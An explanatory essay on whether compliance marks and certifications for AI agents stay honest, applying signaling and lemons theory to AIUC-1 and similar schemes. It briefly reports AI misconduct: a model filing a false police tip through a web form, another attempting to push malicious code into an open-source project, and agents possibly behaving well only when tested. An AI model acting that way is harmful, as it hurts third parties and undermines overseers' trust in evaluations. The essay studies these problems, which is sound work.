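# Can a visible compliance mark for AI agents stay honest once it becomes valuable?

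## What a compliance mark for AI agents claims

A compliance mark for AI agents is a visible or machine-readable sign, such as a badge, seal or signed credential, that a company uses to claim that its AI agent follows stated rules of conduct. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with some independence, such as answering customers, buying goods or changing records in other software. The company whose agent carries the mark is the bearer. The reader is anyone who relies on the mark, such as a buyer, insurer, court or another program. If an outside body decides who may carry the mark, that body is the certifier.

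Compliance marks for AI agents exist because outsiders can see very little of how an agent works. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that companies which invest seriously in safety cannot reliably prove it to consumers, regulators or shareholders, and so earn little for the effort. A trusted mark would help them, but companies with badly behaved agents would also have a reason to want it, and a stronger one as buyers and insurers reward it more. Whether a mark can stay honest under this pressure depends first on exactly what its bearer claims.

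### From the written rule to the reader

Fin is a customer-service agent made by the software company Intercom. Intercom has announced that it holds AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents from a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The certification comes with a badge, which is one step in a chain that runs from a written rule to a test, a certificate, the badge and finally a reader.

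A refund, a hypothetical example from AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, illustrates this chain. AIUC sent the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The risk is that an agent tries to pay a refund it has no authority to pay. Under requirement D003 of AIUC-1, the company must have safeguards that stop the agent's tool calls (the commands through which it operates other software, such as a payment system) from executing unauthorized actions. The company produces its tool permissions, transaction limits and records of past calls as evidence. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional.

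Requirement D004 then calls for outside experts to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. In the refund example, they try to make it take unauthorized actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope. External auditors assess the company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical evaluations, reviews the material and issues the certificate. The process takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to Fin's guide for buyers, *AIUC-1 Certification*. The certificate lasts twelve months, provided the quarterly testing continues. The company also gets an audit report and a badge, which it can put in its website footer, sales material or trust center, the web page where a vendor keeps its security documents. A security reviewer at a bank or airline considering the agent will find the badge there.

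Each step from the rule to the badge loses information. The rule requires safeguards, but a company with decent safeguards may still occasionally pay out a wrong refund. The testers try only some attacks. The certificate's scope is limited to an exact agent, version, tools and uses, none of which a badge in a website footer shows. Intercom's announcement presents the company as certified, although AIUC-1 certificates typically cover specific products. Fin's guide advises buyers to ask for the report, not just the badge, because the report gives the scope, the test results and the version of the standard, which AIUC revises every quarter. A buyer with a security team can do this, but a shopper who wants a refund won't, and neither will a program that only checks for a valid credential.

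### Operator, AI status and conduct

A single badge usually combines three claims: who operates the agent, that it is an AI, and that it behaves in a stated way. AIUC-1 has provisions on each. Under requirement A003, a company can choose to give every agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. Under E016, it must tell users when they are dealing with an AI. Requirements such as D003 on tool calls and C003 on harmful outputs cover the agent's behavior.

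A register can record who operates an AI agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this to a car's license plate. Someone establishes the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent, and authorized parties can look it up when something goes wrong. Thieves can steal credentials as they steal plates, but there is still a definite answer to who operates the agent. There is also a definite answer to whether the other party in a chat is software, and the operator knows it, but the difficulty is getting the operator to disclose it.

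Claims about conduct are the hardest to check because they cover situations nobody has tested yet. A tester can report that an agent refused two hundred improper refund requests, but the reader wants to know whether it will refuse the next one, from a customer with a more convincing story, after a software update. Chan and colleagues caution that it may be difficult to give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint.

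The written rule may also fail to cover a harmful action. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about a killing to the Philadelphia police. The model had been assigned to generate and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit filling in a form. An inspector who checked the agent against that list might well have passed it.

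People with the same evidence can disagree about what it means, and looking something up in a register will not settle that kind of dispute. Brinsa describes a July 2026 test in which another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to push malicious code into a real open-source project. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, replayed the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's replays, and the company's newer models did so in at most 13 percent. Anthropic doubted that the newer models held back because they knew it was a test. The institute was less sure, because the newer models talk about being evaluated far more often in its own evaluations.

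### Who vouches for the claim

The simplest arrangement is self-declaration, in which the bearer awards itself the mark and answers for it later. In certification, an outside certifier decides whether an applicant may carry the mark. In accreditation, a higher body formally recognizes the certifier or test laboratory as competent and impartial. For example, the advisory firm Aprio gained accreditation to certify organizations on the international AI governance standard, as isaacobannon (2026) reported in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*.

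In January 2025, Chan and colleagues described what certification for AI agents would require. They proposed attaching each certificate to an agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools, memory and history, because two copies of the same model can behave quite differently. The proposal needs tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates. Revoking a certificate means withdrawing it before it expires, in a way readers can see. Verifying one means checking separately whether its claims are true and whether it belongs to the agent the reader is dealing with. An agent ID, a container with a unique identifier, would present the certificates together with any link to a legal identity.

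Their examples of what a certificate might contain are fairly modest:

- which tools the agent can access
- how capable it is, after any modifications since its original training
- how much autonomy its operator has authorized
- how it handles sensitive information, for example by deleting it from memory after use

An auditor can largely check an agent's tools and permissions by reading its configuration. Capability is harder to check. Chan and colleagues think it would likely require analyzing the agent's behavior log, and doing that without invading anyone's privacy is an open problem. A claim that the agent deletes sensitive information is directly about its conduct. The proposal is therefore most practical for the claims that have the least to do with how the agent behaves.

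The hope is that a compliance mark will lead developers to compete to make their agents safer. If websites and other agents can refuse to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection, developers have a reason to build those safeguards in. A certificate is sometimes unnecessary. For example, someone who receives code from a software agent can run it to see whether it works, but a company about to give an agent access to its payment system has no such easy check.

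Chan and colleagues also warn that some properties may be impossible to verify, in which case a certificate gives a false sense of security. And certifiers could be "incompetent, captured, or fail to perform any useful certification", where a captured certifier is one that serves the companies it should be checking. They point to TRUSTe, now TrustArc, which sold privacy certification to websites, often without checking them. They cite 2009 research by Benjamin Edelman, which found the certified websites significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones. This is adverse selection, in which the worst applicants seek a mark most because they have the most to gain from it. Chan and colleagues suggest oversight of certifiers and transparency about their processes, but leave the details as a research question.

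### The marks on offer in late 2026

The current marks differ a good deal in what they cover. AIUC-1 covers an agent, or a product built around one. It doesn't define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to submit. Business software companies have adopted it. The automation company UiPath has been listed since February, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026), and the finance software company BlackLine followed in November, according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). In October the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

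Several other marks cover products. One is the AI Trust Mark of the testing company Nemko, for products with AI embedded in them. According to Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark*, the assessment primarily concerns the development process and includes no direct testing of the model, so the mark rests mostly on evidence about procedures. The mark is valid for two years, with annual audits in between. The American safety company UL certifies AI products for three years, a long time for software whose underlying model may change several times a year. Under UL's *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026), the company may write the assessment criteria itself where none exist. The engineers' association IEEE has an ethics mark, CertifAIEd, for AI products and systems. In South Korea, the Telecommunications Technology Association certifies the trustworthiness of AI products and services.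 The European CE mark, which EU law requires for high-risk AI systems, is also a product mark, and manufacturers assess many of those systems themselves.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers the policies, responsibilities and reviews by which a company governs its AI. STAR for AI, a program of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also covers the controls of the company offering an AI service. The alliance's registry also includes UiPath's AIUC-1 entry, so a reader who hears that a vendor "is in STAR" still has to find out on what basis. AIUC argues that provider-level certificates do not show that a particular deployment is properly configured and controlled. It discloses a commercial interest in saying so, but it is right, because a well-managed company can still give one agent too much authority over a payment system.

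Little exists for consumers so far. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* suggests a "Loyal Agent" trustmark for agents that act in their users' interest and includes a mockup. In July, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, started a focus group on identifiable and accountable agents, a step that comes before any formal standard (Constantin, 2026, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*).

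### How much a reader learns from a mark

Whatever a mark covers, its honesty comes down to a number: the chance that an agent carrying it really complies. Let g be the share of all agents that comply with the rules, s the share of compliant agents that carry the mark, and f the share of non-compliant agents that carry it. By Bayes' rule,

chance that a marked agent complies = sg / (sg + f(1 − g))

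The top of the fraction counts the agents that comply and carry the mark. The bottom counts every agent that carries it.

If half of 1,000 agents comply (g = 0.5) and 80 percent of the compliant ones carry the mark (s = 0.8), there are 400 honest marks. If 10 percent of the non-compliant agents also carry it (f = 0.1), there are 50 false marks, and a marked agent complies with probability 400/450, or about 89 percent. Before checking for the mark, the reader would have put the probability at 50 percent.

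If f rises to 0.8, there are 400 false marks and 400 honest ones, and the probability is back at 50 percent. The reader learns nothing from the mark, even though every bearer has paid for its certificate.

If f rises further, marked agents become less likely to comply than unmarked ones. At f = 0.9, a marked agent complies with probability 400/850, or about 47 percent. Of the 150 unmarked agents, 100 comply, or about 67 percent, so a reader who knew these numbers would do better to pick an agent without the mark. Edelman's finding about TRUSTe is an example of this pattern.

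This is because the odds that a marked agent complies are the odds for agents in general, g/(1 − g), multiplied by s/f. The mark therefore raises the odds when s is larger than f and lowers them when f is larger, whatever the value of g. But how far a reader should trust a mark also depends on g. If s = 0.8 and f = 0.1 as before, but only one agent in ten complies, the 1,000 agents yield 80 honest marks and 90 false ones. More than half of the marks are false, even though the certifier is as good as in the first example.

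In the formula, an agent either complies or doesn't, so someone first has to set a threshold, such as one unauthorized refund in ten thousand requests. The term f also covers several different failures. A company may have copied the badge without ever applying, or a careless certifier may have approved its agent. The agent may have behaved well only during the test, or it may have complied then and changed since. Most of these cases won't show up in the certifier's own files. To estimate f, someone other than the certifier has to examine agents with and without the mark, using the same threshold for both.

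## The condition under which a mark stays honest

The share of non-compliant agents that carry a mark depends largely on whether faking it is worthwhile. Economists studying used cars and job applicants and biologists studying peacocks and sparrows have reached much the same answer to this problem. A mark separates compliant agents from non-compliant ones when only compliant agents benefit, on balance, from carrying it. This is called the separating condition, and it compares the mark's value with the cost of faking it.

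### Lemons and signals

The economist George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens when sellers know the quality of a used car and buyers don't. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $10,000, evenly spread, and buyers value every car 50 percent more than its owner does. At a price of $10,000, all the owners want to sell, but the average car is worth $5,000 to its owner and so $7,500 to a buyer, which is the most buyers will pay. At $7,500, the owners of the best cars withdraw, and the average remaining car is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. Each price cut drives out the best of the remaining cars until nobody sells, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

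*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this to networks in which AI agents hire one another. Any provider can advertise for free that its agent is good at summarizing contracts, and nobody checks the claim. Mittal proves that such advertisements cannot distinguish reliable providers from unreliable ones, because unreliable providers can copy whatever reliable ones write. Reliability then costs money and earns nothing, so no provider in the model pays for it. A badge that any company can paste into its website footer is just as uninformative if nobody checks.

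Michael Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how the better sellers can set themselves apart. In his simplest example, some workers produce 1 unit of output and others produce 2, and employers can't tell which is which. Education adds nothing to a worker's output, but y years of it cost the more productive workers y/2 and the others y. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y\* years of education and 1 to everyone else, so studying for y\* years raises a worker's pay by 1. That much education costs a less productive worker y\*, so he doesn't study if y\* is more than 1. It costs a more productive worker y\*/2, so she studies if y\* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, while everyone studies if it is below 1 and nobody does if it is above 2.

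The same reasoning covers warranties, advertising and brand names. *No Pain, No Gain* (Kirmani and Rao, 2000), a review of research on how firms signal quality, reduces it to two inequalities. For a signal to separate high-quality firms from low-quality ones, a high-quality firm must earn more with the signal than without it, and a low-quality firm must earn more without it. If both earn more with it, both send it and buyers learn nothing about quality from it, which economists call pooling.

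### Handicaps and the cost of faking

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because it is a wasteful burden that only a strong bird can bear. He later generalized this into the handicap principle, which holds that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Most biologists accepted it after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that seemed to confirm it.

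In Grafen's example, a male of quality q (a number between 0 and 1) who advertises at level a survives with probability q to the power a. Raising a from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of survival from 90 to 81 percent for a male of quality 0.9, a loss of one tenth, and from 50 to 25 percent for a male of quality 0.5, a loss of half. More advertising attracts more mates, but beyond some point the weaker male loses more than he gains, so he advertises less than the stronger one.

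*A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2026) argues that Grafen misread his own model. Males in the model stay honest because a weak male would lose by advertising like a strong one, however large or small the burden of an honest male's own display. Hurd (1995), Számadó (1999) and Lachmann and co-authors (2001) had already shown with models that a signal can be reliable even when honest senders lose nothing by sending it. In a 2022 experiment with human players, Számadó and colleagues made the honest signal costly in some treatments, free in others and profitable in the rest. Players were honest in every treatment in which the payoff from signaling differed between types of player.

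Számadó and colleagues have campaigned against the handicap principle for years, and their claim that no evidence supports it is stronger than an argument about compliance marks needs. Part of the dispute is about definitions, since some biologists had already redefined a handicap as a signal that burdens weak senders more. But the narrower point comes from several independent models. It implies that an expensive, laborious certification process is no evidence that a mark is honest if the process is equally demanding for good and bad applicants. Számadó and colleagues give the example of edible butterflies, which end up with the same wing pattern as toxic ones if both can produce it equally easily.

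### Badges that rivals enforce

The nearest thing in nature to a compliance mark is a badge of status, a patch of color that takes almost no energy to grow and indicates rank. In winter flocks of Harris's sparrows, the birds with more black on the crown and throat usually dominate the paler ones. Sievert Rohwer (1977), in *Status Signaling in Harris Sparrows*, dyed pale birds black. They did not rise in rank, and the naturally dark birds persecuted them. A year later, Rohwer and Rohwer found that pale birds did rise if they were given testosterone as well as dye, and so could back up the badge in a fight. Birds that got only the hormone fought more, but others did not defer to them.

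*A Socially Enforced Signal of Quality in a Paper Wasp*, by Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale (2004), describes a similar system in insects. The black markings on a female paper wasp's face indicate her size and dominance. Tibbetts and Dale altered some wasps' markings with paint, painted other wasps without changing their markings, and staged contests between strangers. Winners were considerably more aggressive toward losers with altered markings than toward losers with unaltered ones.

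These experiments show that punishment can make a false badge harmful to its bearer, but the general evidence for badges of status is weaker than textbooks long suggested. The standard example was the male house sparrow's black bib. A 2018 meta-analysis by Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues combined published and unpublished data and found that the link between bib size and rank was small and uncertain.

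Számadó and colleagues point out that the badges work only if punishment hurts a weak animal more than a strong one. A strong sparrow can withstand a challenge. Challenges are also frequent, and each one directly tests whether the bird is as strong as its badge indicates. A buyer reading a compliance mark is in a worse position than a rival sparrow, because the buyer can use an agent for months without seeing the situation in which it would break the rules.

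### The window for a compliance mark

To apply the separating condition to a compliance mark, take one year and let:

- V be the extra profit that the mark brings its bearer
- F be the certifier's fee
- H be the cost of really complying with the rules
- C be the cost of merely passing the check, for example by tuning the agent to the test
- p be the chance that someone catches a false bearer
- L be what the bearer loses when that happens

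Suppose for now that complying has no benefit apart from the mark. The profits are then:

| | With the mark | Without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that complies | V − F − H | 0 |
| Agent that does not comply | V − F − C − pL | 0 |

A compliant agent carries the mark if the first entry is above zero, which means that V is more than F + H. An agent that cannot comply stays away if the second entry is below zero, which means that V is less than F + C + pL. The mark is honest if both hold:

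F + H < V < F + C + pL

If the fee is $50,000, complying costs $200,000, and passing the check without complying costs $20,000 with a 10 percent chance of being caught and losing $2 million, the window for the mark's value runs from $250,000 to $270,000. A mark worth less than that doesn't cover the cost of complying, while one worth more also gives companies whose agents cannot comply a reason to buy it.

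The window is C + pL − H wide, or $20,000. The fee F doesn't affect the width because both kinds of applicant pay it, so doubling F to $100,000 only moves the window to between $300,000 and $320,000. Kirmani and Rao distinguish money that a firm spends whether or not its claim is true, such as advertising, from money that it loses only if the claim is false, such as the cost of honoring a warranty. A certification fee is like advertising, while pL is like the warranty cost. Advertising can still separate firms when buyers discover bad quality after one purchase and never return, because the low-quality firm then doesn't recover its spending. A fee can't separate applicants this way if the reader can't recognize a bad agent even after using it.

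Suppose insurers start giving discounts for the mark and large customers start requiring it, so that V rises to $1 million. For the mark to stay honest, pL has to reach $930,000. At a 10 percent chance of detection, L would have to be $9.3 million. If L stays at $2 million, the chance of detection would have to be 46.5 percent. A startup with only $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, whatever its contract with the certifier says, so its chance of detection would have to be 93 percent.

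A certifier can also try to raise C with a test that is hard to pass without complying. At V = $1 million and the original pL of $200,000, passing the test would have to cost a non-compliant applicant $750,000. But C tends to fall over time as people find cheaper ways to fake a sign. *Notes on signaling theory* (2005) gives the example of the winter tan, which was a fairly reliable sign of wealth and leisure until tanning parlors opened.

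Heavier penalties also raise the lower end of the window if investigators sometimes penalize compliant bearers by mistake. If e is the chance of such a mistake, the lower end becomes F + H + eL. In the first example, an error rate of 1 percent adds $20,000 to the lower end, which brings it to $270,000, equal to the upper end, and closes the window. Such mistakes are likely with AI agents, because a reliable agent can still fail once, and a single failure doesn't prove that its operator cheated. It is therefore very important that investigations distinguish cheating from isolated failures, and a bigger fine can't make up for doing this badly.

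### Companies that could comply

The false bearers discussed so far are companies whose agents cannot comply, which is a problem of adverse selection. Moral hazard arises when a company could comply but saves the money because nobody is watching. Kirmani and Rao separate the two because a signal can address adverse selection, while moral hazard calls for incentives.

A company that can comply and has decided to carry the mark earns V and pays F whether it complies or cheats, so its choice depends only on whether H, the cost of complying, is less than C + pL, the average cost of cheating. In the example, it complies because complying costs $200,000 and cheating costs $220,000 on average, even when V is $1 million. But at that V, with the same p and L, a company that cannot comply gains $730,000 by cheating.

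A higher V can even make the first company more honest, if the loss from cheating includes the future income from the mark. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyzed markets in which no court enforces promises about quality. They assumed that all customers immediately hear about a cheating firm and never buy from it again. Even then, firms cheat if the price only just covers the cost of good quality, because they have no future profit to lose. Firms keep their promises only if the total future profit from honest business is more than they could gain by cheating once. Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith's 1776 remark that goldsmiths earn high wages because people trust them with precious metals.

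Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large this profit must be. If customers always detect bad quality quickly, the price of a good product must exceed its cost by r times the saving from making a bad one, where r is the interest rate per period. If they notice it only some of the time, the required premium grows in proportion.

For a compliance mark, suppose there are no fines, and a company caught cheating simply loses the mark for good. Cheating for a year saves H − C. It also puts at risk, with probability p, a stream of honest profits worth (V − F − H)/r. The company complies if

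V ≥ F + H + (r/p)(H − C)

With the earlier figures and an interest rate of 10 percent, V must be at least $430,000. That minimum would fall to $268,000 if detection were certain and rise to $2.05 million if the chance of detection were only 1 percent.

None of this deters a company that cannot comply. If it loses the mark, it is where it would have been had it never applied, except that it has kept several years of extra profit. Without fines, it carries a false mark whenever V is more than F + C ($70,000). The table shows what each company does when losing the mark is the only penalty.

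| Yearly value of the mark | Company that could comply | Company that cannot comply |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Goes without | Goes without |
| $300,000 | Carries it falsely | Carries it falsely |
| $1 million | Complies | Carries it falsely |

Revocation is therefore a strong threat to a company that can comply, but almost no threat to one that cannot. To deter a company that cannot comply, the penalty has to leave it worse off than if it had never applied for the mark. Fines or damages could do this, as could customers who avoid a known cheat more than they avoid an unmarked agent.

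A stricter rule can make a mark less honest by leaving more companies unable to comply. If a standard requires that an agent never make an unauthorized payment, and nobody knows how to build such an agent, even a careful company can't comply. It can either go without the mark or claim more than it can deliver.

These results depend on two further assumptions. Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which firm they are dealing with, and that a firm caught cheating can't start again under a new name. Shapiro assumes that newcomers have to sell at the price of the lowest quality until they have proved themselves. Otherwise, "fly-by-night" firms would enter, sell bad products at the high price for one period and leave. AIUC-1 takes only weeks to obtain, and its badge looks the same on a company's first day as in its fifth year. If readers value a new badge as much as an old one, a newcomer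 has little to lose by cheating.

Shapiro's formula also supports a legal minimum standard. If every agent must meet part of the rules anyway, a company saves less by ignoring the rest, so a smaller premium keeps it honest. The drawback in his model is that some buyers would have preferred a cheaper, worse product.

### A steady level of fraud

So far V has been fixed, but readers who learn that many marks are false will pay less for them. Suppose they would pay an extra $1 million a year for an agent that certainly complies and nothing extra for one that doesn't. If a share t of the marked agents comply, the mark is worth t × $1 million. As long as companies can profit from a false mark, more of them buy one and t falls. This stops when the mark's value has fallen to F + C + pL, or $270,000. Then t is 27 percent, so there are about 270 false marks for every 100 honest ones.

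The market doesn't collapse, because honest bearers still earn $20,000 more than their costs. Readers aren't fooled on average either, since they pay a price that allows for the fraud. But the mark has become a poor guide to any particular agent. And if an agent that certainly complies becomes worth $2 million to readers, with the same enforcement, the honest share falls to 13.5 percent. Raising pL from $200,000 to $600,000 in the original case would lift it to 67 percent. (All this assumes a large supply of companies ready to cheat. With only 100 of them for every 100 honest bearers, they would all carry the mark and half the marks would be honest.)

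Hamilton and Zilberman (2006) found this kind of steady fraud in a full model of markets for environmentally friendly products. Mahenc (2019), in *Watching the Watchers*, counts their paper among the main theoretical work on misleading certification. Consumers in the model can't tell green goods from ordinary ones, but they correctly judge how common fraud is. Fraud is less common when barriers to entry limit the number of firms, and voluntary certification can reduce it, but ordinary policies against polluting production methods can increase it. Fraud could similarly increase if websites and insurers penalize unmarked agents, because that raises V for both honest and dishonest companies.

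When certification can achieve the best outcome for society, Hamilton and Zilberman's ideal certifier charges each firm a fixed fee and pays it a subsidy per unit sold. The example above gives a reason a fixed fee might help here, though it doesn't separate honest bearers from false ones when V is fixed. Raising F by $100,000 drives out false bearers until the honest share reaches 37 percent. The mark's value then has also risen by $100,000, which offsets the higher fee for honest bearers. This works only if C + pL is more than H; otherwise the honest bearers leave first.

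Arguedas and Blanco (2014), in *On Fraud and Certification of Corporate Social Responsibility*, model firms that can make an ordinary product and say so, make an ordinary product and claim that it is responsible, make a responsible product without certifying it, or make a responsible product and certify it. They find that fraud occurs only when fines are at an intermediate level. High fines deter it. When fines are low, consumers disbelieve every uncertified claim, so firms gain nothing by lying, and responsible firms have to pay for certification.

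Arguedas and Blanco assume that certificates are always true, so all the fraud in their model is in uncertified claims. Their result still suggests caution about a mark with no known cases of fraud. The mark may be well enforced, or readers may trust it so little that nobody bothers to fake it.

### Networks of AI agents

Mittal's second theorem gives the separating condition for AI agents that hire one another. A reliable provider pays c_H to obtain a credential, an unreliable one pays c_H + c, and either gains g if others take it to be reliable. The credential separates them if and only if

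c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H

With the fee as c_H, C + pL as c and V as g, the second inequality gives the upper end of the window for a compliance mark. The lower end comes from a corollary in which providers first decide whether to pay to become reliable. They do so if the cost is at most g − c_H, which here is V minus the fee.

Mittal illustrates the theorem with a simulation. Reliable providers succeed at 92 percent of tasks and unreliable ones at 55 percent. When claims are free, almost nobody invests in reliability after a few rounds, and the success rate falls to 55 percent. When faking a claim costs 1.5 times what the provider gains from it, 58 percent of providers invest, and the success rate of the work callers receive stays near 92 percent. The outcome changes at the point where the cost of faking equals the gain, which matches the theorem. Mittal chose the numbers and queried no language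 model, so the simulation provides no evidence about real agents.

Even when the condition holds, the theorem also allows a worse equilibrium, in which callers ignore the credential and so nobody obtains it. Mittal rules this out with a standard refinement, under which callers reason that only a reliable provider would gain from obtaining the credential. Real buyers may take a while to reason this way about an unfamiliar credential.

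Mittal assumes that providers keep their identities, that they deal with callers repeatedly and that callers can check at least some tasks. The first assumption is doubtful for AI agents, because an operator can give an agent a new name in seconds and register a new company in days. If that is enough to escape a bad record, L shrinks to the cost of starting again. Mittal accepts that with disposable identities the problem may have no solution within the network.

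A bank will often deal with its software supplier many times, but a shopper may deal with a store's refund agent only once. Mittal proposes a public log where callers record their experiences, so that callers can rely on each other's experience instead of their own. But this requires callers to notice when something has gone wrong.

The assumption about checkable tasks fits competence, which Mittal's model covers, better than it fits conduct. A caller can test competence by sending an agent a contract whose correct summary the caller already knows, but it has no similar test of whether the agent will ever pay an improper refund.

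Mittal also argues that reputation can make faking expensive enough without fines, because a provider caught overclaiming loses its future premiums. Like revocation, this deters only a provider that could have become reliable.

Many false claims about AI agents may be honest mistakes. Mittal's main concern is the "confident-wrong" agent, which sincerely overstates its own ability. Companies can make the same mistake about their agents. A company that wrongly believes its agent complies doesn't expect to be penalized, so a heavier penalty won't keep it from applying for the mark. The penalty may still persuade the company to test the agent more thoroughly first.

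## What makes a mark valuable and how it is read

The value of a mark, V in the separating condition, determines how much enforcement it takes to keep the mark honest. That value comes mainly from four sources: customers who prefer marked agents, procurement rules that favor them, websites and payment networks that admit them, and laws that protect their developers in court. Insurers may add a fifth by charging certified companies less. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that certification may change little if buyers don't care about it, and observe that labels in other sectors became important when market and policy conditions backed them. Most of the experiments concern customer preference, but the other sources may matter more because they can determine whether a company sells its agent at all.

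### Customers, procurement and access

A mark is most useful to customers when they have no other reason to trust the seller. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, analyzed 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards, whose value depends on their physical condition, which buyers can't inspect. Sellers had paid a grading company to certify the card in 4 percent of the listings, graded it themselves for free in 33 percent, and made no claim in the rest. Sellers were more likely to pay for certification when the card was expensive, and less likely when they had a strong reputation.

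A simple model accounts for this. Suppose a good card is worth v and a bad one nothing, and a share q of all cards are good. The owner of a bad card gets qv by making no claim, because buyers then pay for an average card. Calling the card good brings in v, but the lie later costs the seller D in lost reputation. Lying doesn't pay as long as

v < D / (1 − q)

If 30 percent of cards are good and the seller has $70 of reputation to lose, buyers can believe the seller's own grading of cards worth up to $100. An honest seller does better to pay for certification once a card's value exceeds $100 by enough to cover the grading fee.

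By the same reasoning, a mark for AI agents is worth most to an unknown company whose agent does high-stakes work, such as handling payments. The model assumes that a bad card never passes grading, so it avoids the problem that newcomers have little to lose by cheating. That assumption is much safer for cards than for AI agents.

A procurement rule can make a mark worth an entire contract. American federal agencies, for example, require cloud services to be authorized under a security program called FedRAMP. For AI marks, the evidence of such value is so far little more than a forecast. A witness supporting a verification bill in Ohio told legislators that public schools and health-care purchasers may prefer vendors with a verification mark, according to Citizen Portal.

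Access can be worth even more, since an agent that websites block can't do its job. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a conflict between a platform and a user who wants an agent to operate her account. If the platform can block any agent it likes, users and agent companies invest too little, because the platform can shut them out or demand a share of the profits after they have spent the money. If it can't block any, agent companies spend too little on safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu propose that the platform be required to admit agents certified to meet standards such as user authorization, audit records and limits on the rate of requests, but be free to refuse the rest. Their simulations favor this arrangement, but they chose the parameters for illustration.

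Payment networks are moving in a similar direction. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets merchants recognize approved shopping agents by a cryptographic signature. That approval's value depends on how many merchants turn away agents without it.

### Protection from lawsuits

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given legal protection to developers whose AI models and applications were certified by private organizations. The state's attorney general would have designated those organizations. The March 2025 version gave certified developers civil immunity for harms caused by their AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By May the bill offered only a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). If someone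 sued over an injury or damaged property, the court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system had been careful unless the claimant proved otherwise.

Such a shield makes the separating condition harder to meet. The earlier examples gave V the same value for every bearer, but protection from lawsuits is worth most to the developers who expect the most lawsuits. Suppose a compliant agent costs its developer an average of $100,000 a year in damages and a non-compliant one $1 million. A presumption that halves these amounts is worth $50,000 a year to the compliant developer and $500,000 to the non-compliant one. The presumption may also reduce L, because damages are part of what a false bearer can lose. A liability shield therefore needs a certifier that is very hard to fool and a rule that removes the protection from anyone who got the mark by deception.

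The bill stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the organization backing it, planned a new version with a different type of legal protection. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), business groups opposing a companion bill objected that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent".

SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, but the official summary on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) no longer mentions any liability protection. The law gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", the new name for the certifiers. Their approval may still impress buyers, and perhaps juries, but it no longer gives an automatic advantage in court.

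Similar proposals are at various stages elsewhere. The draft Ohio bill still contains a rebuttable presumption. Virginia has ordered a feasibility study, according to DLA Piper (2026). Fathom (2026) reports that two U.S. representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which would create a market of independent verifiers for the most advanced models, and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot program. Illinois has instead made independent audits compulsory for large developers of advanced AI. Because all of these developers must be audited, an audit doesn't set any of them apart, though its findings might.

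### Experiments on AI labels

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found the largest positive effects. Participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides whom to invite for an interview. Some saw a certification label with an explanation, and others saw no label. Everyone then rated the system's competence and reliability, and their intention to use such systems, on seven-point scales. The table shows how many points the label added.

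| Study | Participants | Label | Trust in competence | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | Listing seven principles | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Listing seven principles | +0.79 | +0.64 |

Studies 1 and 2 used the same simple label and fictional system, and both recruited mostly young people living in Germany, yet the effect was twice as large in the second. Study 3 is the best guide because its sample resembled the British population, and it found the smallest effect. The effect was about the same for high-stakes decisions as for music and television recommendations. Even Study 3 probably overstates a label's effect in a real market, because participants read that each unlabeled system had not received a certification label, which few companies would say on their websites.

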